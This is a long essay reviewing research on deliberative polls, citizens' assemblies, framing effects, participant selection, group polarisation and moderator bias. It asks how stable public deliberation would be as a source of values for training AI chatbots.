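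Lehr and colleagues conclude that participants' values stayed relatively stable while their choices between energy sources changed. If this held generally, a developer would have reason to prefer a constitution of broad principles to verdicts on particular cases. But Luskin and colleagues report significant changes on half of the 18 questions about values and 42% of the 146 questions about policy, which doesn't fit that conclusion well. The changes in values may have been smaller on average, though the importance people attached to using the cheapest fuel fell by more than one point out of ten in all three comparable polls.

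### How much of the change comes from discussion

A deliberative poll combines an invitation, a briefing, conversations at home, group discussion and expert sessions. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) separated the effects of some of these parts in a poll of 132 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and nearby towns in March 2002. The poll covered two local questions: whether to expand the airport's passenger service or end it, and whether towns should share the property taxes they collect from new businesses.

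The researchers randomly assigned eight small groups to discuss the airport first and eight to discuss taxes first. Participants answered the same questions in the initial telephone interview, after the first session, and at the end of the weekend. By the second survey, both halves had received the briefing on both issues and had had the same time to think and talk about them at home, but each half had formally discussed only one. The difference between them therefore measures the effect of the organised sessions, although it doesn't separate the effect of the small groups from that of the experts.

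Nearly all the change on taxes came from those sessions. The main scale ran from −1 (each town keeps its own revenue) to 1 (towns share voluntarily or with state incentives). People who had just discussed taxes moved 0.313 towards sharing, while people who had discussed the airport moved 0.012 the other way. When the airport group discussed taxes later in the weekend, they moved 0.318 towards sharing. On a second tax scale, which compared voluntary with compulsory sharing, the difference between the groups after the first session was weaker and statistically uncertain.

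On the airport, by contrast, the half that had discussed it moved 0.168 towards ending the service and the other half moved 0.085, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither half moved much afterwards. If these figures are taken at face value, about half of the first group's change would have happened without organised discussion, through reading, anticipation or talk with friends and family, but the poll was too small to estimate that share reliably. Fishkin and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence that information alone changes opinion little or not at all, a claim that fits the tax result better than the airport result.

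The same design provides a small test of stability across panels. The two halves came from one population, discussed taxes at different times and questioned experts in separate sessions on Saturday. They ended with similar scores on the main tax scale, 0.250 and 0.232. Their scores on the airport were further apart, at 0.526 and 0.336, where higher numbers favour expansion, but with about 65 people in each half this gap could be chance. The halves were not fully independent, because everyone had the same briefing and attended the same expert session on Sunday.

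Discussion may also make a result less dependent on how the convener counts the votes. Suppose a third of a panel ranks three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so in a series of pairwise votes the winner depends on which pair is voted on first. This can't happen if the options fit on a single line and each person prefers options closer to their favourite, even if their favourites differ. Farrar and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted such a line. It rose over the poll from 52% to 80% for taxes and from 77% to 81% for the airport.

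Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion has more effect on issues people have thought little about. In the year before their poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. America in One Room complicates this explanation, because immigration was already a prominent issue and opinions on it still moved a great deal, then moved most of the way back. Perhaps prominence affects how long a change lasts more than how large it is at first, because people keep hearing about prominent issues after they go home. This is a conjecture from two very different polls, but if it is right, opinions about chatbot behaviour could shift readily in discussion, and the changes could last until the subject became a partisan dispute.

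### Doubts about the polls

Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. The research centre that Fishkin directed received fees from the trademark on his method, and two of Lehr's co-authors helped to stage the Texas polls. Largely the same people designed the procedure, ran it and judged how well it worked, though this does not make the results wrong.

Some observers in Texas suspected that charismatic speakers or peer pressure had swayed the participants. Lehr and colleagues reply that the results changed little when the speakers changed, and that people filled in their questionnaires individually. The consistent results are good evidence that no single speaker swayed the participants, but weaker evidence against a slant that all the polls shared. Committees of utilities, environmentalists and other interested parties oversaw the briefings for every poll, and if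 they had consistently made efficiency look too attractive, all eight panels would have moved towards it. Individual questionnaires also protect only partly against group influence, because people can come to share the opinion of whoever dominated their group.

Another worry is that discussion between opponents makes them more extreme. Psychologists have found that partisans look for flaws in opposing arguments and accept their own side's uncritically, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has warned of group polarisation when discussion is one-sided. Fishkin and colleagues reply that people reason more carefully when they must explain their views to others and expect those views to matter. In America in One Room the parties mostly converged, which supports this reply for that format.

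Self-selection is harder to dismiss. In the Texas polls with complete figures, only 7% to 9% of the people the pollsters tried to reach attended. Participants differed significantly from the other people interviewed on 6% of the policy questions, about what chance would produce. But people who give up a weekend to discuss electricity may be unusually open to persuasion, and similar opinions at the start don't rule that out. The Texas polls also had no control groups, but Luskin and colleagues argue that there was no prominent electricity news that could have caused the shifts, which is plausible for such an obscure subject.

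There were also doubts about whether the new opinions would last and whether people would really pay. Lehr and colleagues accept that customers spend less than they say they will. As evidence that the opinions lasted, they cite a survey that Central Power and Light, the Corpus Christi company, sent to participants more than a year later. It described a wind farm that would add 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills, and participants found the plan acceptable. This is encouraging, but they give no percentages, and the survey asked about a specific, cheap project instead of repeating the original questions. The American follow-up, which repeated its questions and had a control group, is much stronger evidence, and it counts against persistence.

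Other observers thought the initial survey was the better guide to what customers wanted, because most of the public never attends the meeting. This doubt applies equally to AI training, since most of a model's users will not have deliberated about its behaviour. For Fishkin, the purpose of deliberation is to reveal the gap between informed and ordinary opinion. But by July 2020 the Dallas participants had largely returned to their earlier policy opinions. A developer who had trained a model on their September 2019 answers would have needed to justify it to them as well as to people who did not attend.

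## Framing: the campaign finance experiment

Everyone in Dallas read the same briefing, so America in One Room can't show whether people would have ended up with other opinions if the organisers had presented the issues differently. Psychologists call a difference of this kind a framing effect. In the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe programme's result read "200 people will be saved", 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average outcome. When it read "400 people will die", only 22% did, although the two wordings describe the same result. (AI models can be susceptible too: in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), presenting outcomes as losses raised the average probability that a model gave the risky option by 34 percentage points.)

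Political framings usually draw attention to one consideration at the expense of another, rather than describing the same fact in two ways. This kind of framing matters most for public deliberation because anyone who writes a briefing has to decide what to put first.

### When discussion removes a framing effect

In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson studied framings of this second kind for campaign finance reform, which would limit the money in American elections. One framing presented the limits as a threat to free speech, and the other as a way to curb the influence of special interests. Some participants then gave their opinions without discussing the issue. Others first discussed it in small groups, either with people who had received the same framing or with people who had received the other one.

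Among people who did not discuss the issue, those given the special-interests framing supported reform more than those given the free-speech framing. This difference persisted when people talked only with others given the same framing, but disappeared when groups included people given each framing. When Druckman and Nelson asked again ten days later, the framing effect had faded even among people who had not been in mixed groups.

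A likely explanation is that framing mostly works by reminding people of things they already know. Nearly everyone can see that political donations are a form of expression and also that they buy influence, but a framing brings only one of these to mind. A group whose members have all read about free speech can talk for an hour without mentioning lobbyists, while in a mixed group somebody will bring them up. Discussion can therefore cancel a framing only if some members have a competing one in mind, and it can't correct for a consideration that everyone's material left out, such as whether spending limits help incumbents.

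The fading offers only limited reassurance, because a convener normally records a panel's opinions before the framing effect has had time to fade. An assembly that meets for months also repeats its framing every weekend, so the effect has little chance to fade.

Participants, not just organisers, can introduce competing framings. Price, Nir and Cappella (2005), in *Framing Public Discussion of Gay Civil Unions*, drew 235 people from a probability sample of Americans and put them into 50 online discussion groups. Seventeen groups were all conservative, 15 all liberal and 18 mixed. Each group discussed whether the law should recognise gay and lesbian partnerships, under one of two randomly assigned framings, either "homosexual marriage" with "special rights" or "civil unions" with "equal rights".

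Every effect of the framing depended on the group's politics. The marriage framing tended to make liberal and conservative discussions diverge. Groups that received their opponents' framing made more statements in response and expressed more ambivalence than groups that received one that suited their politics. Members of these groups seem to have argued with the framing, even in groups where everyone had received the same one and shared the same politics. The study took place during the 2000 presidential campaign, when both candidates were debating the subject, so participants had many arguments to draw on.

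Price and colleagues point out that they analysed people's conversations, while Druckman and Nelson analysed people's opinions afterwards. A group can object loudly to a framing and still be influenced by it. But together the two experiments suggest that a one-sided framing is most dangerous on subjects that people have rarely heard anyone dispute. A review of the research by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) concludes that framing effects are powerful but not inevitable, because we can always reframe an issue for ourselves or for others. Reframing is much easier with gay marriage than with how a chatbot should weigh a user's instructions against those of the company that deployed it.

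### One briefing pack for everyone

A convener who writes one briefing pack for a whole panel has, in effect, put everyone in the same-framing condition. Deliberative polls use the standard remedy, which is to include the competing framings in the pack. If this works, each participant sees both framings and doesn't have to rely on the group to supply the missing one.

Balancing a briefing pack can work only for disagreements the organisers know about. A pack on whether chatbots should answer medical questions could give the best arguments for caution and for access, and win both sides' approval, yet it might still treat the whole matter as one of patient safety. Someone who thought the real issue was whether a company should profit from frightened people would find nothing in it on that question. Some of the pack's influence may also come before any discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer found in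 2003 that information alone can change participants' preferences before they deliberate.

Recruiting more people doesn't remove the effect of framing. Suppose 55% of the public would favour a rule after reading one reasonable information pack and 45% after reading another. With 1,000 participants, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so fewer than one panel in a thousand would reach a different majority from the one the public would reach with the same pack. A second panel given the same pack would almost certainly agree with the first. This consistency would make the result look trustworthy, but the majority would still depend on which pack the convener had chosen.

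A better test would be to write two packs, give each to a random half of the panel, and survey everyone before mixing the halves for discussion. The gap between the halves in the first survey would measure the framing effect. If a final survey showed that the gap had closed, the convener would have some reason to think that the result didn't depend on either pack. This would cost far less than a second assembly, though it wouldn't detect the effect of any assumption that both packs shared.

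### Climate Assembly UK and its target date

Conveners influence results before anyone writes a briefing, because they choose the question. This is true even when they try hard not to interfere. *Reflections from the Chair* (Ni Shuilleabhain, 2026) reports that in Ireland, parliament steps back from decisions once a citizens' assembly is under way, but by then the government has specified the topic and the prime minister has nominated the chair.

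Such choices can extend to which topics an assembly covers, as Climate Assembly UK shows. Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned it, and its 108 members met over six weekends between January and May 2020. The committees asked how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, a target already set in law. According to *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* (2021), they also told the organisers which topics to drop if time ran short, including freight transport and emissions produced abroad in making goods for Britain.

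Experts then wrote most of the options. In *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations*, Demski, Cherry and colleagues (2025) followed the group of about 36 members who dealt with travel. The members ranked three future scenarios, and their first choices split evenly between two. The assembly's report therefore combined those two, recommending an end to sales of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and a 2% to 5% cut in car use per decade. It left out only the third scenario's cut of 10% per decade. Because each scenario was a package, the votes don't show whether members cared about the date of the ban, the amount of driving or something else.

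Members also said whether they agreed that each of 15 travel policies should be part of the plan, and they approved of most of them. Demski and colleagues suspect acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. The reasons that the report attributed to members also sometimes came from the experts. One slide listed the advantage that "air quality will also improve quickly", and in the report members suggest that "air quality will improve quickly". People may well repeat a phrase because it persuaded them, but a developer who used such reasons to write a constitution would pick up the experts' wording along with the public's values.

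Some members resisted. One refused to take part in the first vote on the scenarios, explaining afterwards that "I didn't own what was being asked of me". Members could use a board to list issues missing from the agenda, and their suggestions led the assembly to discuss recovery from the Covid-19 pandemic. On the final weekend they wrote 41 proposals of their own and voted on them by secret ballot. Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero* gives the results, and several of the proposals took up matters that the committees had fixed or given low priority:

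| Members' proposal | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Reach net zero without pushing emissions to other countries | 92% | 1% |
| Have the government look at freight | 82% | 5% or less |
| Hold further assemblies on issues not yet discussed, perhaps including whether 2050 is too late | 59% | 13% |
| Move the target to an earlier date, as in Finland and Iceland | 35% | 36% |
| Aim for an earlier date that is not legally binding | 35% | 40% |

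The last two proposals were the only ones of the 41 that failed. The members had heard no evidence for an earlier date, and everything they had studied for four months assumed 2050. About a quarter were unsure or didn't mind, and most wanted another assembly that could look at the question. The vote is therefore better evidence of what people say about an alternative nobody has explained to them than of an informed public rejecting faster action.

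Fairness became one of the assembly's main principles although the remit never mentioned it, perhaps because experts raised it or because people care about fairness whatever the topic. A narrow remit may be less likely to exclude a broad value like this than an unfamiliar policy.

The French climate convention of 2019–2020 had a looser remit. Its 150 members were asked for cuts of at least 40% by 2030 "in the spirit of social justice", and they suggested speakers and drafted their own measures with help from experts and lawyers. They produced 149, including strict limits on advertising, and also proposed a law against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature. The looser remit may have led to these bolder results, but so may other differences between the assemblies. The French convention had a budget of €5.4 million, against £560,000 in Britain, and its members were more favourable to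 climate policy than the French public, whereas the British organisers had selected for a representative mix of attitudes to climate change. Demski and colleagues, who observed both assemblies and support this kind of public participation, offer their comparison as a reflection on the two cases, and it can't separate the effect of the remit from these other differences.

An open agenda also gives more influence to members who speak up. In France, a scheduled discussion of a carbon tax was dropped after some members objected, and it is unclear whether the others agreed with them. In Britain, where members could add the topic only at the end, 53% voted for a carbon tax that would be fair to people on different incomes.

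*The Scope of Climate Assemblies* proposes a compromise in which the authority sets a broad subject and members choose what to concentrate on after an introductory weekend. The result would then depend less on the convener, but it would probably also be less stable across panels, since one panel might concentrate on cars and another on home heating. A developer asking the public about chatbots would face the same trade-off. Even an online vote without any briefing has an agenda, set partly by the convener's seed statements.

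### Who should settle moral disagreements?

If answers on particular issues depend so much on the question, a developer might do better to ask how society should settle such issues and train the model to respect the outcome. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe (2022) argue for this approach in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment target*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They had surveyed about 1,000 Americans, who disagreed sharply about questions such as abortion but tended to agree that methods like democracy or a debate between well-intentioned experts lead to good policies. In a follow-up survey, they tested whether people would still agree about these methods when asked different questions.

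Changes to the wording alone made little difference. Agreement stayed about the same when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, and when they asked people to rate the quality of the resulting policy instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. The second change is the more useful check because a tendency to agree with statements could not affect the ratings.

The researchers then wrote versions meant to reduce agreement. Support fell when they specified that the process would reach the opposite of the respondent's view on abortion, when they described decision-makers whose political or moral views differed from the respondent's, and when they reminded respondents that humans have flaws. A reminder to answer truthfully did not reduce support. A democracy that outlaws what you believe in is a different prospect from democracy in general, so these drops are not strictly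 framing effects. They suggest that respondents to the first survey had been picturing a process that would mostly reach conclusions they agreed with.

The largest change came from replacing human decision-makers with AIs. The original survey had described a future society whose members were very intelligent, well educated and well intentioned. The follow-up gave those qualities to AIs that made all the decisions, and agreement was much lower. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe regard the decision-maker as the only difference between the two scenarios, so they take the result as evidence that people trust humans far more than AIs with such decisions. But only the human version included a promise that everyone's physical needs would be met. Some respondents may have disagreed with the AI version because it lacked that promise, and others may have objected to humans losing all control, however wise the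 AIs were.

Either way, people can support a procedure in general without consenting to an AI carrying it out, so a developer who wants that consent has to ask for it explicitly. These respondents also answered alone, without a briefing or discussion. Discussion might have made them more comfortable with the AI scenario or given them further reasons to refuse.

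## Participant selection: assembly lotteries and the Colorado discussion groups

Even when the question and the briefing are fixed, the result can depend on who takes part. Citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery, but organisers can't compel anyone to serve, so they draw from people who have already agreed to take part rather than from the whole public.

### From invitation to panel

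*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual two-stage selection process. Organisers first invite thousands of people at random. Typically only 2% to 5% respond, and those willing to serve form a pool. The organisers then draw the panel from this pool by lottery, subject to quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. Without quotas, the panel would reproduce the pool's biases, such as the usual overrepresentation of graduates.

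Quotas can correct only for characteristics that the organisers record. Suppose a fifth of the population is keenly interested in AI, and organisers invite 10,000 people to an assembly on chatbots. If 8% of the interested people and 2% of everyone else accept, the pool will contain 160 of each. If these proportions are the same at every age and level of education, quotas on age and education will affect which interested people get a place but not how many, and about half the panel will be keenly interested in AI.

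If 70% of the enthusiasts and 40% of the others favour a rule, support will be 46% among the public and 55% on a typical panel. A second assembly recruited in the same way would probably also be about half enthusiasts, so repeating the process wouldn't reveal the error. Education quotas would help somewhat if graduates were more interested in AI than other people, but they can't correct for differences in interest among graduates.

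Organisers can set a quota for the trait itself, as the British climate assembly did for attitudes to climate change. They must first think of the trait and know how common it is, usually from a survey that some people also declined to answer. In its public input experiment, Anthropic instead screened participants for some familiarity with AI.

Quotas on single characteristics also don't control how those characteristics combine. As *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out, a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of young people without having the right number of young women.

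### Evening out the volunteers' chances

Quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection. If a pool has 70 graduates and 30 non-graduates, and a panel of ten must have three graduates and seven non-graduates, each graduate has about a 4% chance and each non-graduate about 23%. But the older selection methods produced far more inequality than the quotas required. They added members one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to break the quotas later. This usually produced a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of selection.

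Flanigan and colleagues wrote an algorithm, LEXIMIN, that chooses a panel by a fair lottery. The fairest lottery gives the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection as high a chance as possible, then does the same for the volunteer with the second-lowest, and so on. LEXIMIN starts with a few panels that satisfy the quotas and finds the fairest way to divide the probability among them. It then adds another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer and recalculates, repeating this until no remaining panel would help. Finally, it draws one panel using the calculated probabilities.

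They compared LEXIMIN with the method that the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used before. These are the results for four of the ten real pools they tested:

| Volunteers | Places | Chance if all were equal | Lowest chance, older method | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% or less | 20.0% |
| 321 | 30 | 9.3% | 0.03% or less | 4.7% |
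| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% or less | 32.5% |
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% or less | 2.6% |

The people with almost no chance of selection under the older method tended to have several characteristics that were overrepresented in the pool. They could not have made up for this by volunteering more often, a possibility Flanigan and colleagues considered. In a typical pool, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had less than a hundredth of the average chance, and when 2% to 5% of people respond, nobody can be a hundred times as likely to respond as the average person. The same sort of person would therefore have been missing from one assembly after another. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels.

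The algorithm distributes chances of selection fairly among the few per cent who volunteered, but not among everyone who received a letter. The 2020 paper on self-selection tried to equalise the chances of everyone in the population of reaching the panel, but Flanigan and colleagues say its assumptions don't fit current practice. The organisers also depend on what volunteers report about themselves. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), if an algorithm concentrates on raising the lowest chances, a volunteer who guesses which characteristics the pool lacks can falsely claim them and raise their own chance of selection to 100%.

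Giving individuals equal chances also doesn't determine which people serve together. Suppose a panel of two must have one man and one woman, and the volunteers are Adam, Ben, Carla and Dina. The organisers could toss a coin between Adam with Carla and Ben with Dina, or choose at random among all four possible pairs. Everyone has a 50% chance either way, but with the coin toss Adam and Dina can never serve together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes spreading the probability over the possible panels as evenly as the constraints allow. If quotas are the only constraint, this is equivalent to drawing names at random until a panel satisfies them, and the paper's algorithm gets the same result quickly. This helps in studying stability because the quotas alone determine the range of panels that might have been drawn, with no further choice by whoever wrote the software.

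### Like-minded groups in Colorado

The mix of participants can also affect how discussion changes their opinions. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 people from Colorado. Small groups from mostly liberal Boulder and from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects, and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

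This is group polarisation, in which members of a group move further in the direction they already leaned. Psychologists have two main explanations. People want the group's approval, so they move towards what seems to be its prevailing view, or a little beyond it to stand out. They also hear mostly arguments for their own side, including some they hadn't thought of, and reasonably find these persuasive.

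In Colorado, discussion made the results less stable across panels. If two developers had each surveyed the participants in one city, their training targets would have been closer together before the discussion than after it. Discussion also reduced diversity within groups, which is a separate problem because conveners often treat agreement as a sign that a principle is safe to adopt. Suppose a developer accepts any principle that 80% of a panel supports. If discussion raises support in a like-minded group from 70% to 85%, the developer will accept the principle although no outsider has had a chance to object.

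Lopsided groups arise by chance, even though no convener would deliberately recruit a panel from one side of an argument. If 60% of a population favours a rule and an assembly seats its members at random in groups of eight, about 11% of the groups will have at least seven people on the same side.

### Why other like-minded groups did not polarise

A larger experiment in Turku, Finland, gave like-minded groups much more structure. The researchers surveyed attitudes to immigration in a random sample of adults and scored the answers from 0 to 14, with higher scores for more favourable attitudes. They left out people near the middle and invited the rest to a day of discussion in the spring of 2012. Of the 207 people who came, some joined like-minded groups and others joined mixed groups with four people from each side. The researchers assigned them at random. Everyone received a factual briefing,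 and each group had a trained moderator and written rules that asked people to justify their opinions and respect other people's. A further 369 people only filled in questionnaires. The average scores changed as follows:

| Initial attitude | Like-minded groups | Mixed groups | No discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical of immigration | +0.67 | +1.79 | +0.49 |
| Favourable to immigration | Slight rise | No clear change | −0.51 |

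The critics in like-minded groups became more favourable to immigration, the opposite of what happened to the conservatives in Colorado. But the researchers had selected people for their high or low scores, some of which were partly due to chance, so we would expect both sides to move towards the middle when they answered again, even without discussion. The critics in like-minded groups moved only about 0.2 more than those who had no discussion. The evidence that like-minded discussion did not polarise the critics is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made them more tolerant.

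The same adjustment makes the supporters look more polarised. Those in like-minded groups ended more than half a point above the level expected from the comparison group. Supporters in mixed groups ended about as far above it, so being among like-minded people probably didn't cause the shift. The day seems to have moved nearly everyone in a favourable direction, and critics in mixed groups moved furthest.

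Learning doesn't seem to explain this, since critics who learned more did not change their opinions significantly more than the rest. Some participants may have felt that hostility to immigration was unacceptable at a university event. But the questionnaires were anonymous, and three weeks later the critics from like-minded groups had become even more favourable, at 6.15 compared with 5.05 initially.

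Turku also shows how self-selection can distort a panel after the lottery. The organisers invited 183 supporters and 183 critics of immigration to the event, and 121 supporters came but only 86 critics. The critics who stayed away had been significantly more hostile to immigration than those who came. The researchers could see this only because they had asked everyone's opinion beforehand. An assembly that had recorded only age and gender might have missed the difference.

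Ordinary panels are mixed, and the best evidence on how much the mix matters comes from three experiments that Farrar and colleagues ran in 2004 and 2005, summarised in J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences in the United States*. The researchers randomly assigned 3,128 people to 330 groups, so some groups leaned left or right by chance. A group's initial opinion influenced its members on 4 of the 34 questions tested. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold for significance, we would expect one or two such results by chance, and four or more about 9% of the time. Group size made no difference, and neither did telling members each other's opinions or having a more active moderator.

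This finding is reassuring for conveners who seat people at random, but it doesn't refute the Colorado result, because random assignment produces few groups as one-sided as those in Boulder. It also doesn't show that groups have no influence on their members, since a persuasive speaker in any group can shift everyone's views.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for the same problem in 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 group-issue pairs. They scored opinions from 0 to 1 and measured polarisation as how far a group's average moved away from the midpoint, towards the end of the scale it started nearer to. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 scores +0.1, and one that moves from 0.6 to 0.5 scores −0.1. They measured loss of diversity as the fall in the standard deviation of the group's opinions. They also checked whether groups moved towards the initial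 opinions of their male, better-educated or richer members.

None of these changes was strong or routine. On average, groups became very slightly more alike and slightly more moderate, and moved slightly away from the opinions of their advantaged members. Some groups could still have polarised while others moderated, leaving an average near zero, and that variation matters for stability across panels. Fishkin, one of the researchers, invented the format. Still, if discussion routinely polarised people, the effect would be hard to miss in 2,601 cases.

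The obvious difference between the studies is that the Colorado groups had no briefing, discussion rules or moderators, while the groups in Turku and in the deliberative polls had briefings and moderators. But the studies also differed in country, subject and mix of people, so comparing them can't show how much structure mattered. *Discussions about the Swedish language in Finland* provides a more direct test. The researchers sorted participants by their opinion on the status of Swedish, a minority language there, and had them talk in like-minded groups. Groups with no facilitator or discussion rules tended to become more extreme, while having both reduced polarisation.

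That experiment varied the rules and the facilitator together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Briefings may help too, by supplying arguments that a like-minded group wouldn't produce. The Colorado researchers later suggested, in a 2010 article, that outside administrators or independent information could dampen the effect. Group identity may also matter. The Turku participants were never told whether their group was like-minded, whereas people from Boulder discussing global warming with other people from Boulder can easily guess. The purpose of the discussion may matter as well. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports a laboratory experiment in which 216 people talked in like-minded or mixed groups and divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion moved their decisions towards a fair division instead of towards extremes.

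For an assembly with a good moderator and a balanced briefing, the greater danger is probably an unrepresentative pool of participants. Good rules may keep a room full of AI enthusiasts from talking each other into more extreme views, but the assembly will still miss the views of people who threw away the invitation.

### Does a different panel produce a different model?

A shift in a panel's opinions matters to a developer only if it affects how the trained model behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested this by training models on different people's ratings. They recruited 1,095 people online, 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany; the rest gave no country. Each person rated five answers that a model without safety training gave to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for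 toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotyping. Participants did not discuss the answers, and most finished in about ten minutes.

About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories and probably describe odds, so the differences on the five-point scale would be smaller. People also disagreed a great deal with others in their own group. Agreement on toxicity was 0.38 among men and the same among women, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

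Ali and colleagues then trained seven small and medium-sized models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings produced less toxic models than training on men's. Models were more emotionally aware when trained on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, and from White rather than Black participants.

They also varied the technical choices. They reduced the rating scale from five points to two, and combined disagreeing ratings in several ways. Finally, they compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. These are the differences in the toxicity of the resulting models:

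| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | 0.044 |
| Keep every rating or use the majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |
| Keep every rating or use only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

Every technical choice in the table affected toxicity more than the choice between men and women did. A panel of only men or only women is also an extreme case. If the effect is proportional to the mix, moving from 50% women to 60% would change the score by 0.0035. A gender quota would prevent that change, but not the effect of choosing a different training method.

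The gap is less clear than it looks in the table. The last comparison partly reflects the amount of data, because discarding every answer on which people disagreed leaves only about 15% of the answers. The amount of data is less likely to explain the difference between keeping every rating and taking the majority vote, because averaging the ratings, which also leaves one rating per answer, reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping them all. A majority vote seems to lose information about how strongly people felt.

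For emotional awareness, the choice of raters mattered nearly as much as the training method. Scores differed by 0.049 between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, and by 0.055 between DPO and GRPO. Training on the emotional-awareness ratings with DPO improved the score by only 0.083 compared with no training, so the liberal-conservative gap was more than half as large as that improvement.

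The scores came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, whose judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time. If its scoring of emotional awareness resembles that of White liberals, models trained on their ratings will score higher for that reason. A higher score is evidence that the groups produced different models, but weaker evidence that one model was more considerate.

Ali and colleagues did not train separate American and German models, so their study doesn't show whether nationality matters. They also chose the five qualities themselves, so someone who thought a chatbot should above all be modest, or obedient to parents, had no way to say so. This probably made the groups look more alike than they are.

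Different groups can produce different lists of values when they choose the values themselves. In *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), students at MIT and professionals from India followed the same process. Each group tried out a chatbot designed to teach history, labelled the values they saw in its answers, and then discussed which ones mattered. The Indian group emphasised religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group emphasised slavery and the treatment of Indigenous peoples. This was a small pilot with unrepresentative groups, and part of the difference came from the topics they chose to ask about, such as Kashmir or the assassination of Malcolm X.

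Both groups said they objected to "bias", but they wanted the chatbot to correct different things. A developer who compared only the labels would have recorded the same principle twice and concluded that the result was stable across panels.

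## Facilitation: human moderators and the Habermas Machine

Two conveners could recruit identical panels, give them the same briefing and still get different results because different people ran the discussions. Facilitators decide who speaks next, when to move on and how to sum up what people have said. Organisers of deliberative polls tell facilitators to keep their opinions to themselves, but this doesn't guarantee neutrality. Some developers now propose to give the job to a language model.

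### Moderators who take sides

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) tested what happens when a moderator openly favours one option. In 2007, 107 students on a politics course at Yale voted on their own coursework, first choosing either three short papers or one short and one long paper, and then choosing between two kinds of exam. The votes bound the whole class, and the students did not know they were in an experiment. Before each vote they talked for 15 minutes in small groups, 24 in all.

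The researchers randomly assigned scripts to the moderators, who were graduate students. Neutral moderators only introduced the topic and closed the discussion. The others argued for one option at the start, halfway through and at the end, and nodded or shook their heads while students spoke. Some of them felt the script left them too little room to influence anyone.

| Less popular option | Moderator | Students | Votes for that option |
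|---|---|---|---|
| One long paper | Neutral | 41 | 17% |
| One long paper | In favour | 32 | 37.5% |
| One long paper | Against | 34 | 3% |
| Cumulative final exam | Neutral | 49 | 6% |
| Cumulative final exam | In favour | 27 | 18.5% |
| Cumulative final exam | Against | 31 | 0% |

The moderators swayed some students who already had a preference, as well as undecided ones. Of the 32 students whose moderators favoured the long paper, 4 had wanted it beforehand and 3 had been indifferent, but 12 voted for it, so at least 5 must have given up a preference for short papers. Moderators who backed the popular option had a smaller effect, but they had few people left to convert, so this doesn't show that supporters of a minority option are harder to sway.

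The size of the effect is uncertain. The 20-point difference on the long paper comes from about seven groups with a moderator in favour, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 41 points. The interval is calculated as if the students were independent. If opinions within a group had a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the interval would include zero. A second analysis, which adjusts for the students' initial preferences, gives a more precise estimate of 23 points, and its interval would still exclude zero after the same correction.

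Each script combined an endorsement with arguments, for instance that the short paper could serve as a draft for the long one. Spada and Vreeland can't separate the effects of the two, so some students may have changed their minds for good reasons. Either way, a different moderator would have produced a different vote.

A seemingly neutral rule about speaking turns had almost as much influence. In some groups, everyone had to be given a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice. This raised support for the long paper by 17 points but made no clear difference to the exam vote. Conveners can forbid moderators from sharing their opinions, but they still have to choose a rule about turns.

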